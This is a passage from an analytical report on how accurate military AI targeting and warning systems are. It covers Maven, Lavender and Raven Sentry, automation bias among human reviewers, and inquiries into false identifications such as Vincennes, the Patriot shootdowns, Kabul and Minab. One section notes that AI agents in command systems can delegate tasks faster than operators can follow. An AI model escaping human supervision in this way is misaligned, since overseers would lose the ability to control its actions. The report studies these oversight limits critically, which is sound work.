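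A single reviewer working around the clock would have 17 seconds for each of 5,000 daily targets. Twenty reviewers on 12-hour shifts would have just under three minutes, and a hundred would have about 14 minutes. The daily total is therefore a poor guide to the quality of review unless the number of reviewers is also known. But armed forces also use this software to reduce staff. Kahn and colleagues describe an American unit in which 20 people using Maven performed about as well as a targeting cell of more than 2,000 in the 2003 Iraq war.

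The Pentagon presents faster targeting as a success. Its chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley (2026), told Congress in May that AI had cut the time needed to synchronise targeting in the Middle East from weeks to hours. In a video that KTVZ describes, Stanley said people used to move detections by hand between eight or nine systems. Much of that work was probably clerical, so removing it does not necessarily weaken any check and may leave more time for review. But each transfer may also have given someone a chance to notice a misidentified target, such as a barn labelled as a launcher.

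Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reports that witnesses at a congressional hearing on 16 September 2026 warned that AI targeting may move faster than people can authenticate the targets, and that human approval may not be enough to ensure control. This was probably the hearing announced in the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*. Its five witnesses came from Amnesty International USA, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, the Institute for Innovative Governance and the University of Massachusetts Boston.

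Human Rights Watch, one of those organisations, had set out its argument in more detail three months earlier. *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) points out that the data behind a recommendation may be incomplete or wrong without any sign of this on the screen. The reviewer then has no way to test the description he or she is judging, and more time would not help if it were spent looking at the same screen.

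The warnings are plausible, but they don't measure how much harm the pace does. To measure it, testers would have to give reviewers the same false reports with different amounts of time and count how many the reviewers approve.

### When reviewers do catch errors

The experiments also provide evidence for human review. By the model's estimate, cadets switched to the AI's wrong answer less than one time in ten, even though they had only seconds to look and no other source to consult. Professional analysts have more experience and may also have maps, earlier images and intercepted signals.

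Retired commanders argue for dividing the work along these lines. Joseph Votel, a retired general, told Task & Purpose that AI belongs in target selection because it can go through large amounts of data much faster than people. David Deptula, who planned air attacks in the 1991 Gulf War, distinguished between AI that supports the chain of decisions leading to a strike and AI that controls it. In practice, that distinction depends on whether the reviewer can tell when the software is wrong and stop the process.

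Research on civilian uses points to similar conditions. A 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that the most effective designs make users think critically about an output and verify it independently. Explanations that were too simple or too demanding could increase misplaced trust, especially among people who knew little about AI. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita draw on accidents with cars, airliners and air defences to recommend combining training, system design and organisational procedures.

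*Human rights in the loop* (Crick, 2026) reports a British parliamentary committee's view that anyone reviewing automated decisions in civilian life must be informed and independent enough to reach an objective judgement. Crick, a government scientific adviser writing in a personal capacity, adds that the reviewer needs the authority and practical power to act on that judgement in the time available.

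Software can help give analysts more time to check each report. If 20 analysts have eight hours to review 10,890 reports, they have 53 seconds for each. If an independent sensor first reduces the reports to 910, they have more than ten minutes for each, enough to look for a third source. The sensor would also discard 90 real launchers, so a commander has to decide whether the extra review time is worth those misses.

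### Testing the reviewer and the software together

Testers have to measure detection probability and false-positive rate for the final decision, after analysts have reviewed the software's output. Testing only the software or only the analysts cannot show how many false reports reach a commander.

Testers should test analysts on the software's own false positives, since those are the objects analysts will have to reject. An analyst may dismiss 99% of randomly chosen barns but only half of the barns that look enough like launchers to fool the recogniser. The software's and analyst's errors can be treated as independent only if the test shows that the analyst does about as well on the second group as on the first.

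Testers can separate automation bias from ordinary mistakes by showing the same false positives to two groups of reviewers, only one of which sees the software's label. Suppose reviewers confirm 5% of the false positives without the label and 20% with it, and confirm 90% of the real launchers either way. For the 10,890 reports, precision after review would be 62% without the label and 29% with it. Hiding the label until the reviewer has recorded a first judgement would then be an easy way to improve precision.

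The test also has to include launchers that the software missed. A reviewer who sees only the software's reports can't find them, and one who sees the whole image may stop searching because the software raised no alert. Kahn and colleagues could not measure these errors of omission, because participants in their experiment could revise an answer only after receiving a suggestion.

Test conditions should match operations in the number of reports per hour, the length of the shift, the sources available and the share of reports that are false. Reviewers who expect half the reports to be correct may behave differently when only one in twelve is. Just Security notes that a bill by Senator Adam Schiff would require tests of how people and machines interact, but that current proposals do not specify how much time, information and independence reviewers need. Testers could vary each in turn, for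 instance allowing 30 seconds, three minutes and ten minutes per report, and record where the error rate begins to rise.

By the rule of three, testers need 300 false reports, all of them rejected, to show that reviewers approve fewer than 1%. These reports should be spread over many reviewers, since one analyst's decisions are not independent. The result applies only to the software version tested. If an update halves the number of false positives, reviewers may trust the software more and check less, so the number of false reports that reach the commander could fall by less than half.

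## Why can the accuracy of a fielded system be so hard to know?

Testers who give reviewers and software 300 false reports can count how many get through. Armed forces seldom publish such a count for a system in use. They may have one and keep it secret, or they may never have made one. A count may also be impossible because the vehicle has burnt or the site lies behind enemy lines. Disclosure would reveal the secret counts and new tests would supply missing ones, but neither would help where the evidence is destroyed or out of reach.

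Outsiders often find it hard to tell which of these is the case. Accuracy figures are public for at least three systems: Project Maven, Israel's Lavender, and Raven Sentry, which forecast attacks in Afghanistan. To use any of these figures, a reader has to know who ran the test, when, on what data, and what they counted.

### Maven's 60%

The most often repeated figures for Maven are that soldiers correctly identify a tank 84% of the time and the software about 60%, or 30% in snow. Nordot credits them to Bloomberg, which published an article by Katrina Manson on the programme in February 2024. OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024) reprints a passage about a live-fire exercise in which soldiers of the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps hit a tank that an AI program had found. In *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (Hendrix, 2026), Manson says the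 corps gave her an unclassified demonstration in about 2023. The figures therefore probably describe the software of that time, and probably came from the corps, which was helping to develop it.

Retellings differ on what the percentages measure. Nordot refers to tanks, while *Maven, a System That Analyzes Satellite Data to Identify Targets* refers to "objects" in tests. Even for tanks, 60% can mean several things. If the software correctly labelled 60 of 100 tanks, the figure is a detection probability, and the software could also have made five false reports or 5,000. If 60 of 100 tank reports were right, the figure is precision, and the software might have missed most of the tanks. If every image showed a vehicle and the software named 60% of them correctly, the test included no images of empty countryside.

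In the earlier example of a million objects with 1,000 targets, a detection probability of 60% and a false-positive rate of 1% would give a precision of about 6%. A figure of "60%" could therefore describe a system whose reports are mostly right, if it refers to precision, or almost all wrong, if it refers to detection probability. The comparison with soldiers is fair only if the soldiers and the system worked on the same images.

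Manson's 2026 book on Maven added more numbers, but they describe early versions. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of the book, reports that more than half of the software's detections were wrong during its first deployment, in Somalia. That figure, at least, is clearly about precision. Another review, *Point, click, destroy*, reports that the models' success rate fell from 70% in Afghanistan to 30% in the Philippines, where people walked in front of green jungle instead of dusty yellow ground. This resembles the loss of accuracy in new scenes on public benchmarks.

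The 30% figure for snow is hard to date. Manson explains in *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026) that Maven's software was not adapted to snow or tanks when Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. The American team gathered more satellite images and had companies retrain the software overnight, using the long column of tanks heading for Kyiv. If the figure dates from before this retraining, it was already old when Bloomberg published it; if it dates from afterwards, retraining had not solved the problem.

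The software has changed since the Bloomberg article. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) describes a 90-day cycle in which companies developed new versions and the corps tried them out. At that pace, about eleven cycles have passed since the article.

Officials have since talked more about speed than accuracy. In 2023, though, Mark Munsell of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which took over Maven's imagery work, said that commanders expect the software to identify every object correctly and locate it to within two metres, and added, "We're not there" (Via Satellite, 2023). Two years later, NGA's director, Frank Whitworth, said that Maven had helped one targeting cell cut its work from hours to minutes in an exercise (Breaking Defense, 2025). NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* credits Maven with "high accuracy".

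*What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that the system helped the United States strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, which it describes as ten times what was possible before. It argues that the software can speed up decisions without loss of rigour, but gives no error rate to support this. It also distinguishes the Maven Smart System, which brings many sources together on one screen, from the target-recognition models that feed it. The US command for the Middle East was already using 179 data sources in 2024. A single accuracy figure for "Maven" would mean little, because accuracy may vary as much from one model to another as it does between snow and sand.

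Official evaluators have had better access. The inspectors general of the Pentagon and NGA completed a joint evaluation of Maven in February 2026, but DoD Office of Inspector General (2026) lists it as classified, with no redacted version. The first evaluation, DoD Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)* (2019), is also classified. An evaluation between those two dealt with contracts, according to DefenseScoop's *Watchdogs move to evaluate NGA's Maven integration*.

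NGA Office of Inspector General's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2026) includes an unclassified summary of the latest evaluation. The inspectors found significant progress in bringing Maven into NGA's work, but no formal process for prioritising and standardising its AI capabilities. They set out to assess how well NGA had integrated and fielded Maven, so even the classified text may not include a false-positive rate. According to DoD Office of Inspector General's *Follow-up Evaluation on Artificial Intelligence Recommendations* (2026), a follow-up that began in June will check what has been done about the recommendations. Kraus adds that Maven has been exempt from reporters' freedom-of-information requests for years. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether a current error rate is secret or does not exist.

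### Lavender's 90%

According to press reports, the Israeli army's Lavender system rated people in Gaza by how likely they were to belong to an armed group. It used data about people instead of images of vehicles, but its accuracy figure raises the same questions. Yuval Abraham (2024) reported the figure in *+972 Magazine*, citing Israeli intelligence officers. According to these officers, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred people the system had selected, about two weeks into the war. The staff judged about 90% of them to be affiliated with Hamas, and the army then authorised wide use of the system.

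This figure measures precision, and a random sample is a good way to estimate it. If the sample had 300 people and 270 were correctly marked, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 86% to 93%. Abraham's sources said that Lavender marked as many as 37,000 people. If precision in that range held for all of them, about 2,600 to 5,200 would have been wrongly marked.

Sampling error is probably the smaller problem. An analyst can see a launcher in a sharp photograph, but has to infer membership of an armed group from intelligence. If the checkers relied on the same phone records as the software, they could have repeated its mistakes. The officers also said that the definition of a Hamas operative changed, and that a broader version included police and civil defence workers. If so, the 90% applies only to the definition and threshold in use when staff took the sample. The figure also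 does not measure whether a person was in a particular building when a strike hit it.

The Israeli army denied using an AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is one. It described the software as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said that analysts must examine each target independently. If that is right, the 90% figure cannot be a classifier's accuracy. To settle the dispute, an outsider would need the sample, the evidence behind each judgement and the software's output at the time. The army may have kept these records secret, or it may not have kept them at all, in which case repeating the original check may now be impossible.

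### Raven Sentry's 70%

US-led forces in Afghanistan built Raven Sentry in 2019 and 2020 to predict insurgent attacks on district and provincial centres. The software combined commercial satellite images, press reports and social media with conditions such as the weather (Spahr, 2024, *Raven Sentry*). Attacks were more likely, for example, on dry nights with little moonlight and temperatures above 4°C. When enough unusual signs coincided, the software issued a warning for a specific place and period, such as the Jalalabad provincial centre from 1 to 12 July.

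In October 2020, analysts determined that the system had reached about 70% accuracy, but Spahr does not say what the 70% is a percentage of. A hypothetical set of 100 forecasts, each for one centre over one 12-day period, shows why this matters.

| | Attack | No attack |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | 7 | 27 |
| No warning | 3 | 63 |

The system predicted 7 of the 10 attacks and was right in 70 of the 100 forecasts, so both its detection probability and its accuracy are 70%. Yet only 7 of its 34 warnings, or 21%, came before an attack.

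The length of the warning period also affects the score. If attacks on a centre happen at random, once every 60 days on average, the chance of at least one is 18% in 12 days and 39% in 30 days. Lengthening the warning period from 12 to 30 days would therefore roughly double the warnings' precision without making the system any better at forecasting.

Spahr reports that during testing, the model responded to more than 41 attacks or similar events in five historically violent provinces, in most cases with more than 48 hours' warning. This count is encouraging evidence about detection, but it leaves out warnings that no attack followed. Quiet provinces would have produced more of those. The team deliberately accepted some false positives, as in cancer screening, and analysts compared each warning with other intelligence.

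The figure came from people working on the project. Spahr also took part in the project, though his tour in Afghanistan ended in July 2020. The figure dates from the month the system began running full-time, so it mostly reflects testing. The war ended ten months later. If someone kept records of warnings and attacks from those ten months, they could still yield a better figure.

Those records could not distinguish a false warning from one that prevented an attack. If a warning brought surveillance aircraft to Jalalabad and the insurgents called off their attack, the record would show a warning without an attack, just as it would for a false positive. To measure the effect of warnings on attacks, the team would have had to withhold some warnings at random and compare the outcomes, and few commanders would leave a town unprotected for that purpose.

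### Checking only some nominations

In war, analysts tend to verify the nominations they happen to have evidence for. Suppose a system nominates 1,000 objects, analysts verify 200 of them, and 180 of those are real targets. An official could truthfully report that 90% of verified nominations were right. But overall precision could be anywhere from 18%, if the other 800 were all wrong, to 98%, if they were all right.

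If analysts verify a share v of the nominations and find that a share q of those are correct, overall precision lies between

v·q and v·q + (1 − v)

The gap between the two is the share that nobody verified. With q at 90%, the limits are as follows.

| Share verified | Lowest possible precision | Highest possible precision |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 18% | 98% |
| 50% | 45% | 95% |
| 80% | 72% | 92% |
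| 100% | 90% | 90% |

Verifying more nominations doesn't help unless the share verified also rises. Verifying 2,000 of 10,000 leaves the same range as verifying 200 of 1,000.

The extremes are unlikely, but the true figure could easily be far from 90%. Perhaps analysts verified the 200 objects in open country, where the view was good, while the other 800 were in towns. If half of those 800 were right, overall precision would be 58%. The 90% figure could also be too low. If analysts checked the 200 most doubtful nominations and 97% of the rest were right, overall precision would be about 96%.

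Choosing the 200 at random would solve most of the problem. With 180 correct, the 95% interval would run from about 85% to 94%. But the analysts would have to reach a verdict on every object in the sample, including those under cloud. If they could decide on only 160 of the 200 and found 144 of them correct, the precision within the sample could be anywhere from 72% to 92%, depending on the other 40.

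Measuring a fielded system's accuracy requires evidence that is independent of the system's output. A reviewer's click on "accept" records agreement, which may result from automation bias. After a strike, an analyst who sees a burnt-out vehicle may record it as a launcher because the target nomination listed one.

### Missed targets and a changing opponent

Analysts rarely look at objects that the software didn't flag, so most missed targets go uncounted. In the example of a million objects, a system that has found 900 launchers has a detection probability of 90% if it missed 100 others, but only 50% if it missed 900.

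Checking a random sample of unflagged objects can still leave the detection probability uncertain. If analysts examine 3,000 of them and find no launcher, the rule of three gives a 95% upper bound of 0.1% on the share of unflagged objects that are launchers. Among roughly 989,000 unflagged objects, that allows for almost 1,000 missed launchers, so the detection probability could be as low as 48%.

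A second source can give a better estimate. Suppose intercepted radio signals lead to 50 launchers, and the software had already flagged 35 of them. The estimated detection probability is then 70%, give or take about 13 percentage points. This works only if launchers that transmit are as easy to see as those that stay silent. Crews that are careless with their radios may also be careless with their camouflage, which would make the estimate too high.

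Successful strikes can lower the software's detection probability. Suppose an opponent has 60 launchers in the open, which the software finds 90% of the time, and 40 well-hidden ones, which it finds 20% of the time. On average, it finds 54 of the exposed launchers and 8 of the hidden ones, for an overall detection probability of 62%. If strikes destroy all 62, then 6 exposed and 32 hidden launchers remain, and the detection probability on the next search is only 31%, even though neither the software nor the launcher crews' behavior has changed.

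Opponents usually change their behaviour. Spahr recalls that Iraqi insurgents burned tyres in the streets to obscure the view from American aircraft, and that guerrillas in Vietnam dug tunnels to hide from observers overhead. Others may learn to corrupt the data an AI system uses. Some changes are unintended. *Point, click, destroy* notes that Maven's algorithms struggled with Russian tanks whose turrets had been blown off. Counting such a wreck as a working tank would inflate an estimate of the opponent's strength.

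A test result can therefore go out of date while the evidence is still being collected. A team that records 20 independent sites a day would have 1,800 after a 90-day development cycle. If none of them produced a false positive, the team could put an upper bound of 0.17% on the false-positive rate, but the next version would be arriving by then.

### Chained models and agents

The recogniser is increasingly one part of a longer chain. CSIS describes an example from Palantir, maker of the Maven Smart System, in which detections from drones went to an AI agent that recommended next steps. An agent is a program that works towards a goal over many steps and chooses which tools and sources to use.

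Accuracy can fall quickly along a chain of steps. If each of five steps is right 95% of the time, independently of the others, all five are right 77% of the time. With twenty steps, this falls to 36%. A real chain may do better, because a later step can catch an earlier mistake, or worse, because an earlier mistake can make a later step less accurate. For example, a planning model that performed well in tests with correct maps may fail when a recogniser has marked launchers that don't exist.

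Agents can also count one piece of evidence twice. Suppose a recogniser misidentifies a barn as a launcher and an agent stores the report in its memory. If another agent later finds that report and treats it as independent confirmation, the identification will seem far more certain even though there is no new evidence.

In June 2026, the Pentagon launched Agent Network, a project to have AI agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and present options to commanders. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) report in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* that the announcement promised "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight" throughout development and use, and they ask what such testing could establish.

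They say justified confidence requires a claim about the system, evidence from tests, and an argument for why the test results should hold in use. For agents, they consider the argument the weak part. They reviewed 240 documented testing practices and identified eight assumptions behind them, which they sort into four groups.

| What testers usually assume | How an agent can break the assumption |
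|---|---|
| They can define the system's possible behaviour and inputs well enough to sample them (specifiability) | The agent chooses its own sources and tools, including some that were not in the test |
| The system in use is the one they tested (stability) | Its memory grows, so it may behave differently next week without an update |
| Results for the parts carry over to the whole (composability) | Two agents can each produce a valid plan, and the plans can conflict |
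| A person can supervise the system (supervisability) | Agents delegate tasks to one another faster than an operator can follow |

Repeating a test only partly solves this. A tester could give an agent the same search for launchers 300 times and count how often it nominates the barn. But to make the runs comparable, the tester has to reset the agent's memory each time, whereas an agent in the field keeps its memory.

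Richard and colleagues conclude that the documented methods do not support broad claims about how such a system will behave, but they think narrower claims are possible if the methods for supporting them mature. Developers could limit the agent to a stated mission, such as searching one district with five named data sources, and build in rules it cannot override, for instance that it may not nominate an object based on the recogniser alone. Testers could check each step as well as the final answer, since an agent can find the right site for the wrong reason. They could also report how much its results vary between runs.

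Some evidence about a system can come only from using it, so Richard and colleagues treat approval as a decision that commanders have to keep renewing. Where evidence is missing, they recommend making a particular person or office responsible for the remaining uncertainty and setting conditions under which a test result expires. The addition of a new data source might be one such condition.

The study analyses testing methods using documents and expert interviews, and does not measure any system's error rate. It also leaves out conventional recognisers and does not assess how testers could show that human supervision works. It gives good reason to ask what Agent Network's tests will cover, but it is not evidence that the system will fail them.

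### Secrecy and testing

Developers can fairly reply that a system can be tested even if the results are secret. Asked about NGA's progress with AI, Whitworth said, "We all want a report card, and there are some metrics", in The Cipher Brief's *Leveraging AI in No-Fail Mission for U.S. Intelligence*. In 2024, NGA launched a pilot programme to accredit AI models for analysing imagery. Testers and evaluators took part in the 18th Airborne Corps' exercises, which Probasco says progressed from simple simulations to live fire. When soldiers noticed that changing weather had made an algorithm less accurate, the developers improved it.

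There are also good reasons to keep some results secret. A table of detection probabilities by weather would help an opponent decide when to move its launchers. Probasco, who had access to the developers and attended an exercise, thought it inappropriate to publish details of the Maven Smart System while it was in use.

This reply is a good answer to the claim that official silence means nobody has tested Maven. It is not evidence that the results were good or that the tests measured false positives. According to Probasco, General Michael Kurilla, who led the corps and later US Central Command, judged the project by how efficient targeting became. A unit can become more efficient by that measure while its precision falls. Kuntz (2025) argues in *Artificial Intelligence And War* that the Pentagon lacks the tools to predict how accurate and robust its algorithms will be. If so, some of the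 missing figures do not exist, even in classified form.

The companies that supply the software can't provide the missing information about its accuracy. Manson told Hendrix that no supplier can see everything the military does with its tools on classified networks. A company may know how its model performed on its own test images without knowing how often the model was wrong in Iran.

### What independent examiners could measure

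An independent body with access to classified records could establish several of the missing figures, most easily where the software keeps detailed logs. Supporters of Maven have told Manson that the system tags every piece of data, so that investigators can trace what happened.

| Figure | Evidence needed | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| What Maven's 60%, Lavender's 90% and Raven Sentry's 70% counted | Original test records | A clear answer, if the records survive |
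| Share of nominations that reviewers reject, and time spent on each | System logs | An almost exact figure |
| Precision of current nominations | A random sample, checked against sources the software did not use | An estimate within a few percentage points |
| Detection probability | Friendly vehicles hidden at known sites, or a second source in war | A good estimate for the test sites, a rough one for war |
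| False-positive rate | Thousands of independent sites without targets | An upper bound of perhaps 0.1%, until the next update |
| Attacks that a warning prevented | A comparison with warnings withheld at random | Probably no figure |

Precision, the share of nominations that are correct, would be a good first thing to measure. If 360 of 400 randomly chosen nominations were correct, the estimate would be 90%, give or take 3 percentage points. The examiners would need a separate sample of that size for each theatre or type of weather they wanted to report on, and would have to count the cases they could not decide. They could then report publicly that precision was above 80% in every theatre, and keep the figures for snow and cloud classified.

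## What have false positives led to?

A false report lowers precision by the same amount whether an analyst discards it or a commander fires because of it. The consequences of false reports are recorded mainly in accident inquiries, most of them into events that happened before armed forces used machine learning. We can learn from these inquiries how false identifications get past checks, but not how often AI makes such errors.

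| Case | Taken for | Really | Where the error entered | Machine learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| USS *Vincennes*, 1988 | Attacking fighter | Airliner | Crew's reading of correct data | No |
| Patriot and Tornado, 2003 | Anti-radar missile | British jet | Classification rules, with no friendly reply from the jet | No |
| Patriot and F/A-18, 2003 | Ballistic missile | American jet | Radar track that resembled a missile | No |
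| Kabul, 2021 | Car with a bomb | Aid worker's car | Human reading of drone video | None known |
| Minab, 2026 | Military site | School | Outdated target data | AI helped with targeting, but its part in this strike is unclear |

### An airliner taken for a fighter

On 3 July 1988, the cruiser USS *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used. About seven minutes later the cruiser shot down the airliner, killing all 290 people on board.

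*Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof, 2026) names automation bias as a primary cause, because the ship's Aegis combat system showed the airliner with a fighter icon. The US Navy's inquiry, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, gives evidence against this. The ship's recordings showed an aircraft climbing steadily along a commercial route and transmitting a civilian code, but crew members told the captain that it was descending towards them. One also reported a military code associated with Iranian F-14 fighters, which he had probably picked up from another aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas. The fighter icon may have been just a label that the crew had given the track.

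Several checks could have stopped the attack. A crew member looked for the flight in the airline timetable but missed it because it had left 27 minutes late. The cruiser sent radio warnings, but the airliner did not respond. A nearby frigate, USS *Sides*, had judged the aircraft harmless, but this did not change the captain's decision. He decided to fire less than four minutes after first hearing of a possible threat. Fogarty's team thought that stress and the expectation of an attack had led the crew to distort the data unconsciously. They recommended making altitude easier to read on the ship's displays. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay the victims' families $61.8 million.

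### Allied jets taken for missiles

Patriot is an American air-defence system that tracks objects by radar and classifies them by rules about speed, height and course. In the 2003 Patriot cases, the first error was in the software's classification. On 23 March that year, a battery in Kuwait classified a returning British Tornado as an anti-radar missile diving at it. The crew fired, killing both airmen in the Tornado.

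The British Ministry of Defence's board of inquiry (2004) found that the rules for recognising anti-radar missiles were so broad that a Tornado descending to land could satisfy them. Their designers had wanted to cover missiles from all over the world. The second check, a coded radio question that friendly aircraft answer electronically, failed because the battery had not loaded one set of codes and the Tornado's equipment probably had a fault. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide and could not easily consult headquarters because their communications equipment was still in transit. Their training covered generic threats but gave little attention to recognising false alarms.

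Ten days later, a Patriot shot down an American F/A-18 that the system had taken for a ballistic missile, killing the pilot.

The Pentagon's Defense Science Board (2005) attributed part of the problem to the volume of friendly air traffic. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in a month, while Patriots engaged nine ballistic missiles. With up to 60 batteries operating, there were millions of opportunities to misclassify a friendly aircraft. At one fatal error per million, three million opportunities would produce three shootdowns on average. The board also found that Patriot's procedures were largely automatic and that crews had learned to trust the software. This approach would make sense under heavy missile attack, but crews in this war faced few missiles and many friendly aircraft, so the board recommended more human control.

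### A car in Kabul

On 29 August 2021, an American drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, seven of them children. Three days earlier a bomber had attacked the airport, and American forces had intelligence that another attack might involve a white Toyota Corolla. Analysts followed such a car for about eight hours. It belonged to Zemari Ahmadi, who worked for an aid organisation. They thought the water containers he loaded were explosives.

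Lieutenant General Sami Said, the US Air Force's inspector general, blamed the strike on confirmation bias and poor communication. Each ordinary stop on Ahmadi's route looked suspicious to people who already thought he was a bomber. The last check before firing was to look for civilians, but the strike team missed a child whom Said's team later found in video from about two minutes before the strike. Said recommended giving somebody in the room the job of challenging the prevailing view. The Pentagon did not punish anyone for the strike.

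Just Security's *A Feasible Precaution Ignored* suggests that an algorithm trained to find car bombs may have flagged the car in Kabul as a target. It offers no direct evidence for this, and people can make the same mistake without an algorithm. In November 2015, US forces in Ramadi struck a building after seeing a man drag an "unknown heavy object" into it. The object was a child, according to military files obtained by The New York Times. Better video might have prevented that error, but in Kabul the cameras showed the containers, and the uncertainty was about what was inside them.

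### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. According to Amnesty International's analysis of satellite images, the school stood less than 100 yards from a Revolutionary Guards naval base and had once been inside its perimeter (Livingstone, 2026, *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push*).

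The number of dead is disputed. In March, Iran's ambassador to the United Nations said at least 175 people had died, according to The Independent's *Old intelligence and AI?* (2026). Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 adults had died, according to Egypt Independent. Later counts are lower. *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026) cites counts of 156 deaths, including 120 schoolchildren, from Minab's prosecutor and 157, including 123 children, from independent investigators.

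The Pentagon has not published its findings. Investigators submitted them in April to US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, and an official told the outlet behind Egypt Independent's report that the delay came from failures that went back years. In October, Pentagon officials intended to hold the report until after the November elections, according to Bloomberg reporting cited in *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (DeCamp, 2026). It was still unreleased on 26 November, when *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reviewed the case. The US came closest to a public admission in May, when Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, acknowledged that the inquiry had "correlated" the strike with an American missile.

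The fullest official account is therefore from the UN's fact-finding mission on Iran, which reported in September. According to Anzalone (2026), in *UN Report*, its investigators rejected the idea that a missile meant for the base had strayed. They concluded that US forces had aimed at the school building. According to The Jerusalem Post's *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*, they found that the United States had relied on inadequately checked intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was there. They also found that US forces had failed to update their information and had acted recklessly, and saw reasonable grounds to believe that the attack was a war crime.

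#### A note that never reached the target list

Leaks from the American inquiry explain why the information was so old. US databases listed the compound as military, although walls had separated the school from the base by 2017 at the latest and a 2018 satellite image showed a football pitch and playground markings. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) takes these details from a Bloomberg investigation.

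An analyst noticed the changes in 2019 and recorded them in a digital intelligence tool that had no link to the official target database, so the note never reached the people choosing targets. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, citing the *Los Angeles Times*, adds that analysts reviewed the building several times but no one updated the database, and that at least two other intelligence databases have never been connected to it. The database, known as MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual entry, and its automated replacement is years late.

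Two human checks might have caught the error. Target vetting, in which analysts test the intelligence behind a target, is optional under US doctrine, and it is unclear whether anyone started it for the school. The other check was review by specialists in preventing civilian harm, but Bloomberg's sources said none had looked at the site. Central Command's team of these specialists had shrunk from ten people to one, though ProPublica reports that "a handful" of posts were refilled for the Iran campaign.

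#### What part did AI play?

Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, reports that senior officials confirmed that the Maven Smart System was used to identify priority targets and help choose weapons for the campaign. Their confirmation does not establish that Maven chose the school. In March, sources told Semafor that people, not AI, were to blame.

In Bloomberg's later account, the software played an indirect part. Officials described overreliance on Maven to build and vet target lists quickly. Some staff expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence about Minab, but it did not. Palantir, which makes Maven, replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding gaps in it, and that there was no evidence of a fault in its software.

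There is strong evidence that the intelligence was outdated, but the evidence that people relied too much on Maven comes from unnamed officials. No public evidence shows that a recogniser examined an image of the school and labelled it a military building. It is also not publicly known whether Maven, or a language model within it, put the school on the target list or only passed on an existing entry. Records of who or what added the target, and of what the reviewers saw, would answer both questions.

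Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) argues that asking whether AI misidentified the school is too narrow, because AI can also make existing failures worse. This seems right. An outdated database can mislead a slow planning team too, but a team that strikes more than 1,000 targets in a day has less chance of noticing the error.

Public evidence linking machine learning to particular strikes is rare. After US strikes in Iraq and Syria in February 2024, Central Command's chief technology officer, Schuyler Moore, confirmed that Maven's algorithms had helped identify targets. Airwars, which tracks civilian casualties, notes that the Pentagon later admitted one civilian casualty. The casualty alone does not show a false positive, since a civilian can be hurt near a correctly identified rocket launcher.

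### Why a perfect image classifier could have passed the school

Suppose a recogniser never mislabels an object in an image. It could still have let the Minab entry through in several ways.

The recognition software might never have run, because planners usually take fixed sites from a database and may not use software that searches images for launchers to choose them. If it did run, its list of classes might have included "building" but not "school". In that case, the label "building" would have been correct and would have matched the database. The software might also have used an image taken before the wall was built, when "part of a military compound" was the correct label.

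Testing could also miss the problem. If testers take their ground truth from the target database, they will treat "military" as the correct label for the school and mark a recogniser wrong for identifying it as a school.

The number of stale entries depends on the age of the information. If a share c of sites changes from military to civilian use each year, the share of entries that are wrong after t years is

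1 − (1 − c)^t

If 0.5% of the listed buildings changed use each year (an invented rate) and the information were seven years old, 3.4% of the entries, or 34 of 1,000 targets, would be out of date. A better sensor or a stricter threshold would not change that number. Planners would have to compare each entry with recent evidence of how people use the building.

### False alarms of nuclear attack

Attack-warning systems also report targets that are not there, and their operators have only minutes to determine whether an alert is real. None of the three best-known false alarms involved machine learning.

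On 9 November 1979, screens at the North American air-defence command, NORAD, and at other American command posts showed a massive Soviet missile attack. Fighters took off, as did the president's airborne command post, though the president was not aboard. *NORAD's Missile Warning System: What Went Wrong?* (US General Accounting Office, 1981) traced the alert to test data that had entered the live system. Officers established within minutes that the alert was false by checking the satellites and radars directly, none of which had detected a launch. NORAD then built a separate site for testing.

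In June 1980, a faulty computer chip caused two more alerts. NORAD's computers tested their lines to other command posts by constantly sending messages that reported zero missiles. The chip replaced some zeros with twos, so the command posts saw 2 missiles, then 200 or more. Bomber crews started their engines. The numbers were inconsistent from one moment to the next, NORAD's own screens showed nothing unusual, and the sensors again showed no attack. Alan Borning's *Computer System Reliability and Nuclear War* (1987) notes that standard error-checking codes would have caught the fault.

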